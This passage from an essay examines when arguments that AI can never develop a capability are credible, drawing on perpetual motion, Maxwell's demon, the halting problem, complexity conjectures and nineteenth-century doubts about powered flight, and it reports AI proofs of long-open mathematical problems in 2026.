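# When arguments that AI cannot develop some capability deserve credence

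## What a claim of impossibility says, and how language models work

An impossibility argument concludes that something cannot be done at all, not just that it is hard, expensive or far off. Educated people in the nineteenth century accepted two similar-sounding arguments of this kind, one that no machine could run forever without fuel and the other that no machine heavier than air could carry a person. The first conclusion still stands. Gliders had already cast doubt on the second when the Wright brothers made the first powered flight, which Today in Science History dates to 17 December 1903.

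Arguments of the same form are common in the study of artificial intelligence. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that machines in general, or language models in particular (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), cannot reason, introspect or have goals. It would be useful to know in advance which of these arguments resemble the one against perpetual motion and which resemble the one against flight, because an impossibility claim is also a forecast. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, note that the conservation of energy predicts that no perpetual-motion machine anyone has ever built will work. A claim that AI can never do something is likewise a prediction about every AI that anyone will ever build, unless its author meant something narrower, as is often the case.

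### Senses of "cannot"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten everyday sentences containing "cannot" or a near equivalent, each true for a different reason. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. People cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast.

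We can sort claims of impossibility by the set of facts, K, that the speaker holds fixed. Something is impossible relative to K when the facts in K together guarantee that it does not happen. Disputes about AI mostly involve five choices of K.

| Sense of "cannot" | What the speaker holds fixed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contradictory | Logic and the meanings of words | A married bachelor |
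| Against physical law | The above, plus the laws of nature | A signal faster than light |
| Beyond one design | The above, plus a particular kind of machine | A hot-air balloon reaching the Moon |
| Beyond one training method | The above, plus the way the learner acquires its abilities | A person learning to swim from books alone |
| Not by a given date | The laws of nature, plus the tools, money and knowledge that people will have by then | London to New York within the hour, this year |

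K grows with each of the first four rows, and the more a speaker holds fixed, the more things are impossible. So anything impossible in one of these rows is also impossible in those below it, but not necessarily in those above. The last row doesn't follow this pattern, because a proof that one design will fail does not settle what people will have by 2035. They may build a different design.

Public debate confuses the claims in these rows. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) classify people who doubt that AI will transform society, and find that those called sceptics make very different claims. By their summary, the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn hold that intelligence arises only from biology, which makes a non-biological intelligence impossible. They also count the economist Daron Acemoglu as a sceptic, but he deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects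 to the next ten years. A genuinely intelligent machine built fifteen years from now would disprove the philosophers' conclusion but not Acemoglu's estimate.

The same sentence about AI can be true in one row and false in the next. An example is "a language model cannot multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out its working". As a claim about logic or physics, this is false, since a pocket calculator shows that no law forbids a machine from doing the multiplication. As a claim about the usual training method, it has good support. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) starts from earlier findings that large models, including GPT-4, fail at the task even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task.

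The claim is also false as a claim about the design. The same paper compares two models that use the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The one given ordinary fine-tuning fails. The other succeeds after learning by "implicit chain of thought", in which the training examples at first include the intermediate steps, and the trainers gradually delete them until the model has to produce the answer alone. A different change to the training, which uses no written steps at all, also led to perfect accuracy.

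As for dates, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released in 2019. Anyone who had forecast in 2019 that no language model would manage this before 2024 was wrong by November 2023 at the latest. On five-digit numbers GPT-2 Medium went from 2% to 96%. (This earlier method bolts a second component, an emulator, onto the model to stand in for the missing steps, so the 2025 comparison is the cleaner evidence about the design.)

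Someone who concluded from the 2% result that transformers cannot multiply would have mistaken a fact about training for a fact about the design. A failed test involves only a particular model with a particular training history, but people usually want to draw a more general conclusion from it.

### The parts of an impossibility argument

Suppose a farmer wants water from a well fifteen metres deep, and a neighbour explains that no pump can bring it up. A suction pump does not really pull water, the neighbour points out. It removes air from the pipe, and the atmosphere pushes the water up from below. The atmosphere can hold up a column only as high as its pressure p allows, given the density of water ρ and the strength of gravity g:

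h = p / (ρg) = 101,325 / (1,000 × 9.81) ≈ 10.3 metres

Fifteen is more than 10.3, so the water stays in the well.

The *target* of this argument, the capability it is meant to rule out, is raising water fifteen metres. Its *limiting principle*, the law or theorem from which the impossibility is supposed to follow, is the cap on the height of a column that air pressure can support. Its *bridging premise* is the claim that the real machine meets the conditions under which the principle applies, which here means that the pump sits at the surface and works by suction. Its *scope* is the set of designs it covers, and by saying "no pump" the neighbour claimed that it covers all pumps. Its *margin* is the distance between the target and the limit, here 4.7 metres, which better seals or smoother pipe cannot close.

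The physics is correct, but the conclusion is wrong because a pump at the bottom of the well pushes the water up, and atmospheric pressure doesn't limit how far it can push. The bridging premise is false of that pump, so the argument applies only to suction pumps at the surface. If the neighbour had said that nothing can lift water past ten metres, the farmer could have pointed to a thirty-metre oak, which lifts water from its roots to its top leaves. The oak is an *existence proof*, a known thing that already has the capability. Philosophers say that an argument that would rule out the oak as well as the pump *proves too much*.

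Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, breaks down impossibility claims in physics in a similar way. A "no-go theorem" is a proof that some theoretical goal is out of reach. Dardashti describes it as a contradiction between the goal and a set of physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework in which the derivation takes place and sometimes background physics. The contradiction shows that at least one of these items, including the goal, must be given up, but not which one. Physicists have tended to give up the goal, which Dardashti finds unsurprising because it is the only item that nobody has established yet. This can be the wrong choice. In Dardashti's main example, most particle physicists stopped trying to combine two kinds of symmetry because of a 1967 theorem, but within a few years three groups had combined them by using a more general algebra than the theorem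 assumed.

Dardashti's goal corresponds to the target, and the assumptions, mathematics and framework are divided between the limiting principle and the bridging premise. Scope is not a separate part of the scheme, because it follows from the rest, but arguments about AI need a name for it because a proof about one kind of network is easily reported as a result about all machines. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) accounts for scope in its definition, which says that an impossibility theorem shows that a problem cannot be solved "as described in the claim". The blog post *no go theorems* (2013) likewise treats it as crucial to determine exactly how far a new barrier extends.

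The bridging premise often goes unstated. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about formal systems of arithmetic, that machines cannot match human minds. Armstrong and colleagues point out his unstated premise that a program on a real computer behaves more like a formal agent that instantly knows everything it could prove than like a human being, who doesn't. The theorem doesn't address how real programs behave, so judging such a premise requires some knowledge of the machine.

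### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. The network consists of simple units in layers, with connections whose strengths are called weights. Given some text, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training compares this output with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty:

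loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To produce text, a program picks a token from the model's output, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

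The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with an attention step, in which every position takes in information from earlier positions, weighted by estimated relevance. A second step then processes each position separately. The number of layers is the same for every token, however hard the question.

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is hard for a model that answers immediately, because it must work out each digit of the answer in one pass through its layers. The multiplication involves sixteen products of single digits. The rightmost column of the sum contains one of them, the fourth column from the right contains four, and each column also depends on carries from the columns to its right. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* found that under ordinary training the loss stopped improving on the middle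 digits, whose columns contain the most products, because the model never learned to connect distant digits.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes, and can then read, before it answers. It lets the model do more computation than a single pass through its fixed stack of layers allows. Each extra token means another pass through all the layers, and a partial result, once written down, is available as input to every later pass. The amount of computation can therefore grow with the difficulty of the problem. Writing out the steps also makes the model slower. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, GPT-2 Medium ran at 14% of its normal speed on five-digit multiplication when it wrote them out. Developers have decided that the gains justify the slowdown, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics,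 coding and science to systems that spend more computing power on intermediate steps.

Pre-training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Developers then train it further. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. The reward may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right. With an automatic check, training strengthens any line of working that leads to correct answers, even if no human ever wrote anything like it. The claim that "it only learned to imitate text" is therefore accurate for a base model but not for the products that people use.

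Those products contain more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access and other software. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as a calculation, another program carries it out, and the result goes into the text the model reads next. A system with a calculator can easily multiply four-digit numbers, so the scope of "language models cannot multiply" depends on whether the speaker means the network alone or the whole system.

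Most of these ingredients are newer than the objections. Claude Shannon used statistics to predict letters and words in 1948, before Lucas made his argument in 1961 and Searle published the best-known philosophical objection to machine understanding in 1980. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system which learns only from the form of text cannot learn its meaning. Chain of thought and reinforcement learning were not yet standard parts of language models, and came into wide use from 2022. Tools reached the main chatbots in 2023, and large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems appeared in products in 2024.

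An objection's age is not a reason to reject it. Lucas and Searle made arguments about every possible program, so a new kind of program doesn't make those arguments stronger or weaker. But some objections rely on the bridging premise that the model answers in a single pass, or that it has only learned to predict human text. Both premises were true of GPT-2 but are false of the systems in use now.

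As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, carrying out long tasks through tools with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, called the abilities of such systems "jagged" because the same system could pass difficult exams and fail at some basic tasks. Many of the tests that were hard for them then are now largely solved.

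## Perpetual motion and uncomputable problems: limits that held

The case against perpetual motion is older than the physics that now supports it. In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise to work out how hard a ball on a slope pulls downhill. He imagined a closed loop of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls hung over a triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other. Four balls rested on the long slope, two rested on the short one and eight hung underneath.

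If the four balls outweighed the two, the loop would start to slide. Once each ball had moved into the next one's place, the arrangement would be the same as before, so the loop would keep sliding forever. Stevin thought this absurd and concluded that the loop stays still. The eight hanging balls pull equally on both ends, so he could remove them, and the remaining four must balance the remaining two. A ball therefore pulls half as hard on a slope twice as long for the same height, which is correct.

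Stevin gave no reason why endless motion is absurd. (Modern physics allows a frictionless loop to keep moving at a steady speed. It doesn't allow a loop to start itself from rest, because such a loop could drive a mill for nothing.)

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris resolved to stop examining proposed perpetual motion machines. The resolution also covered three problems in geometry: using only a straight edge and compasses to construct a square with the area of a given circle, an angle one third the size of a given angle, and a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. The Academy had a rough argument from mechanics against the machines, that a finite force cannot have an unlimited effect, but it had no proof that the constructions were impossible. Pierre Wantzel proved this for the angle and the cube in 1837. Every length that a straight edge and compasses can produce is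 a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation, which showed that the square cannot be constructed either.

The Academy turned circle-squarers away partly because of its own experience. It reported that in more than seventy years of submissions, nobody who sent a solution had understood the problem. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the computer scientists Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) repeat a similar point from David Richeson's history of these problems, that people knew for a long time that trisecting the angle was impossible, although they had no proof and no idea what one would look like.

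All four refusals have stood. But a record of failure is weak evidence on its own that something is impossible. Attempts at human flight also had a long record of failure before two men flew across Paris in a balloon in 1783.

### From a premise to a law

The argument against perpetual motion became much stronger in the nineteenth century, when physicists connected it to the measured behaviour of heat. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get from heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one. He considered an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to carry the heat back to the hot body. A better engine running between the same two temperatures could drive the ideal one in reverse, returning all the heat and leaving some work over in every cycle. Carnot took this to be perpetual motion, so he concluded that no engine can do better than a reversible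 one.

His theory of heat was wrong. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. In the 1840s James Joule showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, about 772 foot-pounds for each pound of water warmed by one degree Fahrenheit. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson then repaired the argument in 1850 and 1851. The work left over would come from the heat of the cold body, they reasoned, so the pair of engines would create no energy. To exclude it they needed a new premise, now called the second law of thermodynamics. In Thomson's version, no engine can turn heat into work by cooling a single body below the temperature of everything around it. The limit on engines came out of the repair intact:

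maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold body / temperature of the hot body)

with both temperatures in kelvins. An engine working between 800 K and 300 K can turn at most 62.5% of its heat into work, whatever its design.

In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz started from Stevin's premise that no arrangement of bodies can supply work endlessly from nothing, and derived the conservation of energy. This expressed the premise in terms of a quantity that people could measure. The argument applies to every machine, because the balance between energy going in and energy coming out does not depend on the mechanism inside. An examiner can therefore reject a perpetual-motion wheel without finding the flaw in its levers.

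The bridging premise still needs checking. In the 1760s the London jeweller James Cox built a clock that nobody had to wind, and he exhibited it as a perpetual motion machine. The clock worked because changes in air pressure moved a large quantity of mercury, which wound it. It therefore had a source of energy, and the law didn't exclude it.

### Maxwell's demon

A ship that took heat from the sea and turned all of it into work would need no fuel, yet it would not violate the conservation of energy. Only the second law of thermodynamics rules it out, and that law is less secure because it concerns the average behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell described how a being that could handle molecules one at a time might violate it. He imagined a box of gas divided by a wall with a small door that a tiny being can open without effort. The being lets fast molecules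 pass to the right and slow ones to the left. The right half gets hotter and the left half colder, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. Thomson later called the being a demon.

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition back to the empty end while the surroundings keep it warm. One molecule in a volume V exerts a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume doubles gives

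W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from half the box to the whole box, = kT ln 2

At room temperature, 300 K, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The box is now as it was at the start, so the demon can repeat the cycle indefinitely. Szilard inferred that locating the molecule must take at least as much energy as the demon gains, but he did not show why this would be true of every possible measurement.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that a different step, erasing memory, must release heat. Erasing a one-bit memory sets it to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The second law requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so erasing the bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. In 1982 his colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon. He argued that a measurement can in principle use no energy,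 but each one leaves a bit in the demon's memory, which the demon must clear to return to its starting state. Clearing it uses up all the energy the molecule supplied. A demon with a billion blank bits could gain about three trillionths of a joule before it had to stop.

Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's figure in 2012. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water. The light formed two traps side by side, and the bead represented a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps, tilted the arrangement so that the bead ended up in a chosen trap, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat released by each erasure from the bead's path. Quick erasures released more than the minimum. When the team slowed the cycle to tens of seconds, the average fell close to kT ln 2 and levelled off.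 Some single runs released less because the water jostles the bead at random, but the law applies only to the average.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in the late 1990s that this defence is circular. Landauer used the second law to derive the cost of erasure, so anyone who doubts that the law applies to demons has no reason to accept the cost. This seems right as an objection to a proof that demons are impossible. But the evidence for the law is that physicists have spent more than a century looking for the strongest case against it, and the case they settled on produced a number that an experiment could check.

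### Programs that nobody can write

Alan Turing needed no experiment to find a limit on computation in 1936. He described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite table of rules, and proved that no such machine can answer certain questions about machines of the same kind. Later logicians restated his result in terms of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. No program can do this correctly for every program and input.

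Suppose that somebody has written this tester, H. A programmer can use it as a part of another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether p halts when p's input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so the tester cannot exist.

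Logicians call this a diagonal argument, because of what happens when they list all programs in a table. The entries here are made up.

| | Given the text of P1 | Given the text of P2 | Given the text of P3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | **halts** | loops | halts |
| P2 | loops | **loops** | halts |
| P3 | halts | halts | **halts** |
| D | loops | halts | loops |

D does the opposite of every entry on the diagonal, so it differs from each program on the list in at least one column. But if H existed, D would be a program too, and the list contains every program, so H cannot exist. The proof doesn't depend on how H works or how long it takes, so a faster computer or a cleverer method makes no difference.

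The bridging premise, known as the Church-Turing thesis, is that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a real machine can. It is not a theorem, but Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no seriously proposed counterexample. The closest is a thought experiment about a computer that falls into a black hole and finishes its nth step in 2⁻ⁿ seconds, completing infinitely many steps in one second. Language models don't come close to testing the thesis, because they multiply and add numbers, which a Turing machine can also do.

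Real computers, unlike Turing's machines, have a fixed amount of memory. In principle, this makes it possible to decide whether a program halts by running it until it either stops or returns the whole memory to an earlier state, after which it can only repeat itself. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody can use this method on a real program.

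In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended the result beyond halting. He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof of Rice's theorem turns a tester for the property into a tester for halting. For example, if the property is "outputs *yes* for at least one input", we can check whether a program p halts on input x by writing a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and then outputs "yes". The new program has the property exactly when p halts on x. Other properties need only a different last step. *Impossibility Results in AI* recommends the theorem as a tool for proving limits on AI, and concludes that results of this type rule out complete guarantees of security.

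### What the theorems leave possible

Both theorems are about testers that must be right about every program. In the 1980s Fred Cohen proved in the same way that no program can detect all computer viruses without error. Companies have sold useful antivirus software ever since, because customers can tolerate some misses and false alarms.

A tester that may also answer "don't know" never has to be wrong. It can run the program for an hour, check for a few kinds of loop that never end, and otherwise answer "don't know". The theorem implies that any such tester leaves infinitely many programs undecided, because a programmer could fill in a finite number of gaps by hand and produce the complete tester that the theorem rules out. But the gaps can be rare. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that, for one standard type of Turing machine, a simple method decides almost all cases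 as the machines get larger. It works simply because a typical machine with random rules soon runs off the end of its tape.

People can also settle particular cases, including hard ones. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of the roughly 17 trillion Turing machines with two symbols and five states halt when started on a blank tape. The slowest one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Programmers who want a guarantee about their own program can write it so that it is easy to reason about. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, and proved that its 8,700 lines of code meet its specification.

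AI systems can also settle particular cases. Mathematicians had designed a 744-state Turing machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis, so that machine never halts.

Nobody has shown that people escape the limit. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, the theorem applies to people as it does to programs. If it couldn't, people might be able to do more, but no one has ever had a reliable method for telling whether an arbitrary program halts. In 167 years of work on the Riemann hypothesis, for example, mathematicians have not been able to tell whether a program that searches for a counterexample would halt. Some philosophers, including Lucas, have argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds exceed machines. Without some such claim, an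 argument from the halting problem to "machines cannot be intelligent" would apply equally to people. The same caution is needed with recent proofs, some using Turing's diagonal construction, that language models must sometimes output falsehoods.

### Problems that take too long

Many problems that a program can solve in principle would take too long in practice. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

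Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, and NP is the class for which it can efficiently check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for everything in NP. Tens of thousands of problems in NP are NP-hard, so either all of them have efficient methods or none does. Most researchers believe that none does, or equivalently that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof, by people or by machines.

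NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. One NP-hard problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a logical formula. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, and a computer that tried a billion each second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) describes how Marijn Heule and colleagues settled a formula with 3,745 variables in 2016, using about four years of processor time spread over 800 cores. Their program discarded most of the assignments without trying them.

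When an exact answer takes too long to compute, people often settle for an approximate one, but approximation has limits too. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group by coin flip cuts half of the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible cut. For years nobody could improve on this figure or say whether it was a real limit.

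The answer depended on a conjecture that Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of k values and each constraint links two variables. The constraints are "unique", meaning that each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, the puzzle is easy, because you can guess the value of one variable and follow the constraints to the rest, which takes at most k guesses. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture was that the puzzle becomes hard when a few constraints must fail. For large enough k, it would be NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 1%, and the same would hold for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains, even a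 poor approximation would be extremely hard to find. Khot and three colleagues had shown in 2004 that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than Goemans and Williamson's ratio is NP-hard.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture and hundreds of other results. According to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced them. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports the reaction of the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years and had always believed the conjecture, though many colleagues doubted it. She found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI, and its central construction unlike anything in the earlier literature. By November she was giving a talk on the proof. The release also included a version verified by the proof checker Lean, and direct proofs for Max-Cut and related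 problems that do not rely on the conjecture.

The model that found this limit runs on ordinary computers, so the limit applies to it too. If P ≠ NP, neither it nor any successor on such hardware will find an efficient algorithm that guarantees 88% of the best cut on every network. A successor might still do better than 88% on the networks people care about.

In November AI found more limits. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. Fortnow thinks P ≠ NP itself is still far out of reach. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also proved that the best possible exponent for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers is exactly 9/4. This result covers only methods built from addition,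 subtraction, multiplication and division, and Gasarch points out that there is no such proof for circuits that work directly on bits.

Limits that researchers had only conjectured held up less well. On 1 November 2026, Gasarch revisited the Unique Games Conjecture and three other conjectured limits that he had given reasons for believing two years earlier.

| Conjecture | Claimed limit | What AI found |
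| --- | --- | --- |
| 3SUM | Finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes about n² steps | A method that takes n^1.9992 |
| All-pairs shortest paths | Finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps | A method that takes n^2.9995, for whole-number distances |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Satisfying formulas with n variables, in clauses of three, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0 | A method whose exponent grows more slowly than n |
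| Unique Games | Rough approximation is NP-hard | A proof |

Gasarch's main evidence for the three supposed limits that were later disproved was that many people had tried and failed to do better. The Paris Academy relied on the same kind of evidence about squaring the circle. Gasarch thought the case for P ≠ NP was stronger because an efficient method for one NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for every problem in NP, and it would be surprising if they all had one.

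The old limits were nearly right. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for the third conjecture tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later. The hypothesis is mathematically false, but OpenAI's original algorithm did not invalidate predictions based on it about how long real formulas would take to solve.

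### A forecast for mathematics

Dean and Naibo used the proved limits to make a forecast about AI. Settling open questions in mathematics, they argued, will remain difficult for computers for essentially the reason that it is difficult for people. Their argument has three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the right measure of its difficulty is the difficulty of deciding, for an arbitrary statement, whether the axioms prove it.
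2. Deciding this is extremely hard, and for the usual axioms no program can do it.
3. When a problem is that hard in general, no hardware that people can build will solve arbitrary cases of it.

They conclude that AI will not substantially reduce the difficulty of finding proofs.

The second premise is secure. If a program could always decide what the usual axioms prove, it could decide halting, because a program that halts can be proved to halt by listing its steps. Weaker axioms do not help much. A method that always works exists for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such method needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, or about 10³⁰⁸. Rabin drew a pessimistic conclusion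 about AI from results like these, and Dean and Naibo set out to update it.

Dean and Naibo also considered the successes that AI could already claim. In 1996 a program called EQP solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, by finding a 13-line derivation after eight days of computing. The formula with 3,745 variables came from a question about colouring the whole numbers with two colours, and the full record of its solution takes up more than 200 terabytes. Dean and Naibo classed both as brute-force search. They added that the statements were of a simple logical type, "there is an object with such-and-such a property", which a search can confirm by finding the object. They knew of no high-profile open question that a computer deserved credit for settling, and accepted that such a case would bear heavily on their argument.

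Within two years there were several. Dean and Naibo's own examples of high-profile questions included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, which AI also solved in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that *every* whole number has a certain property, so checking numbers one by one can never prove it. Dean and Naibo note that any question becomes a search if you look through possible proofs instead of numbers. But Alpöge's first computer-checked proof had 17 million lines, far too many for anyone to find it by going through possible proofs in order.

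None of this contradicts the theorems Dean and Naibo relied on. Their argument fails at its first premise, because the theorems concern arbitrary statements and mathematicians don't choose their questions arbitrarily. Dean and Naibo had raised this objection themselves and thought it was of "considerable import". They drew an analogy with testing whether a number is prime, which has long had a shortcut for numbers that are one less than a power of two. The questions mathematicians care about may also have enough structure to allow shortcuts, and in that case we can infer little about them from a theorem about the hardest statements.

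According to Gasarch, OpenAI's model attempted roughly 4,000 problems before the October release and had results, some of them partial, for 372 groups of these problems. Later models will probably solve many of the others. The weaker claim that no model will have a method for settling every mathematical question still holds, because such a method would also decide which programs halt.

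## Flight and rockets: arguments that failed

In the 1880s, the people who proposed perpetual-motion machines often proposed flying machines as well. Mather complained about these people in *Flying-Machines* (*Popular Science Monthly*, November 1885), but felt certain that somebody would eventually solve the problem of flight. Mather wrote that birds completely refute anyone who calls a flying machine impossible.

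### Le Conte's fifty-pound limit

The geologist Joseph Le Conte answered Mather in the same magazine in 1888. Newspapers reprinted the core of his argument as Popular Science's *A Flying Machine*. It has three premises, which he called indisputable facts:

1. No flying animal can weigh much more than fifty pounds. Natural selection has had ages to produce a heavier one and has failed.
2. An animal is a far more effective flying machine than any that people can hope to build, so a successful machine cannot weigh more than fifty pounds either.
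3. A machine with its fuel and its engineer cannot weigh less than 300 or 400 pounds.

Le Conte concluded that a machine that raises, sustains and propels itself in the air is physically impossible.

Mather's birds prove that something can fly, which Le Conte had never denied. He argued that a machine heavy enough to carry its engineer could not. No bird he knew of weighed more than about a sixth as much as such a machine. He also pointed out that a bird's "engineer" is a brain of perhaps an ounce, while a machine's is a man of 150 pounds. So birds did not show that such a machine could fly, and Le Conte could use them as evidence for a limit.

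Le Conte's first premise is roughly right about living birds, but not about all flying animals. In 1971 Douglas Lawson found the bones of a pterosaur, *Quetzalcoatlus*, in Texas. Many palaeontologists now think it flew and weighed 200 to 250 kilograms (440 to 550 pounds), which is heavier than the lightest flying machine Le Conte thought possible.

The second premise was the weakest, and Mather had already given reasons to doubt it. Steel is stronger than muscle, and a ship's propeller works much better than a fish's tail, so we have no reason to expect that evolution has found the best way to fly. Le Conte's reasoning would also imply that no machine much heavier than the largest living land animals, which weigh about ten tons, could move itself over land. Yet in 1888 much heavier locomotives were pulling trains all over the United States.

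Light engines existed too. Mather described a steam-powered model that John Stringfellow had exhibited in London in 1868. It weighed twelve pounds with its boiler and water and produced a third of a horsepower, or one horsepower for every 36 pounds of aircraft. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot and had a 12-horsepower engine, or one horsepower for every 62 pounds. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* described another engine of the period that weighed sixteen pounds and produced one horsepower. A light engine was not enough for flight, since Stringfellow's model ran down a sloping wire and did not rise, but Le Conte's argument required that no such engine could exist.

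He also made the target harder than necessary by requiring the machine to raise itself. Mather did the same, and calculated the power needed for a 600-pound machine with the same wing area per pound as a crane. Lifting it straight up by blowing air downwards would take at least 18 horsepower. Once it was up and facing a wind of 23 miles an hour, the air pushing on its tilted wings would carry almost half the weight, and seven and a half horsepower would be enough. The Wrights avoided having to lift their machine straight up by running it along a rail until it was moving fast enough for its wings to carry it.

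In 1887 the astronomer Samuel Langley began to measure these forces with a whirling table, a long rotating arm that carried objects through the air. In 1889 he mounted a stuffed frigate bird, condor and albatross on it and found that they stayed up only at much higher speeds than living birds need. His later models also needed much more power than birds do to carry the same weight on the same wing area. Le Conte was right that birds are more efficient, but a less efficient machine can still fly if its engine supplies the extra power. In 1891 Langley estimated from tests on flat plates that one horsepower could keep 200 pounds in the air at about 45 miles an hour. The estimate was too hopeful, because a real machine has a body and struts that add drag, but flight would be possible even if the true figure were much lower.

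Le Conte took these experiments seriously. He returned to the subject in the *Popular Science Monthly* in 1894 and named fallacies in his own argument.

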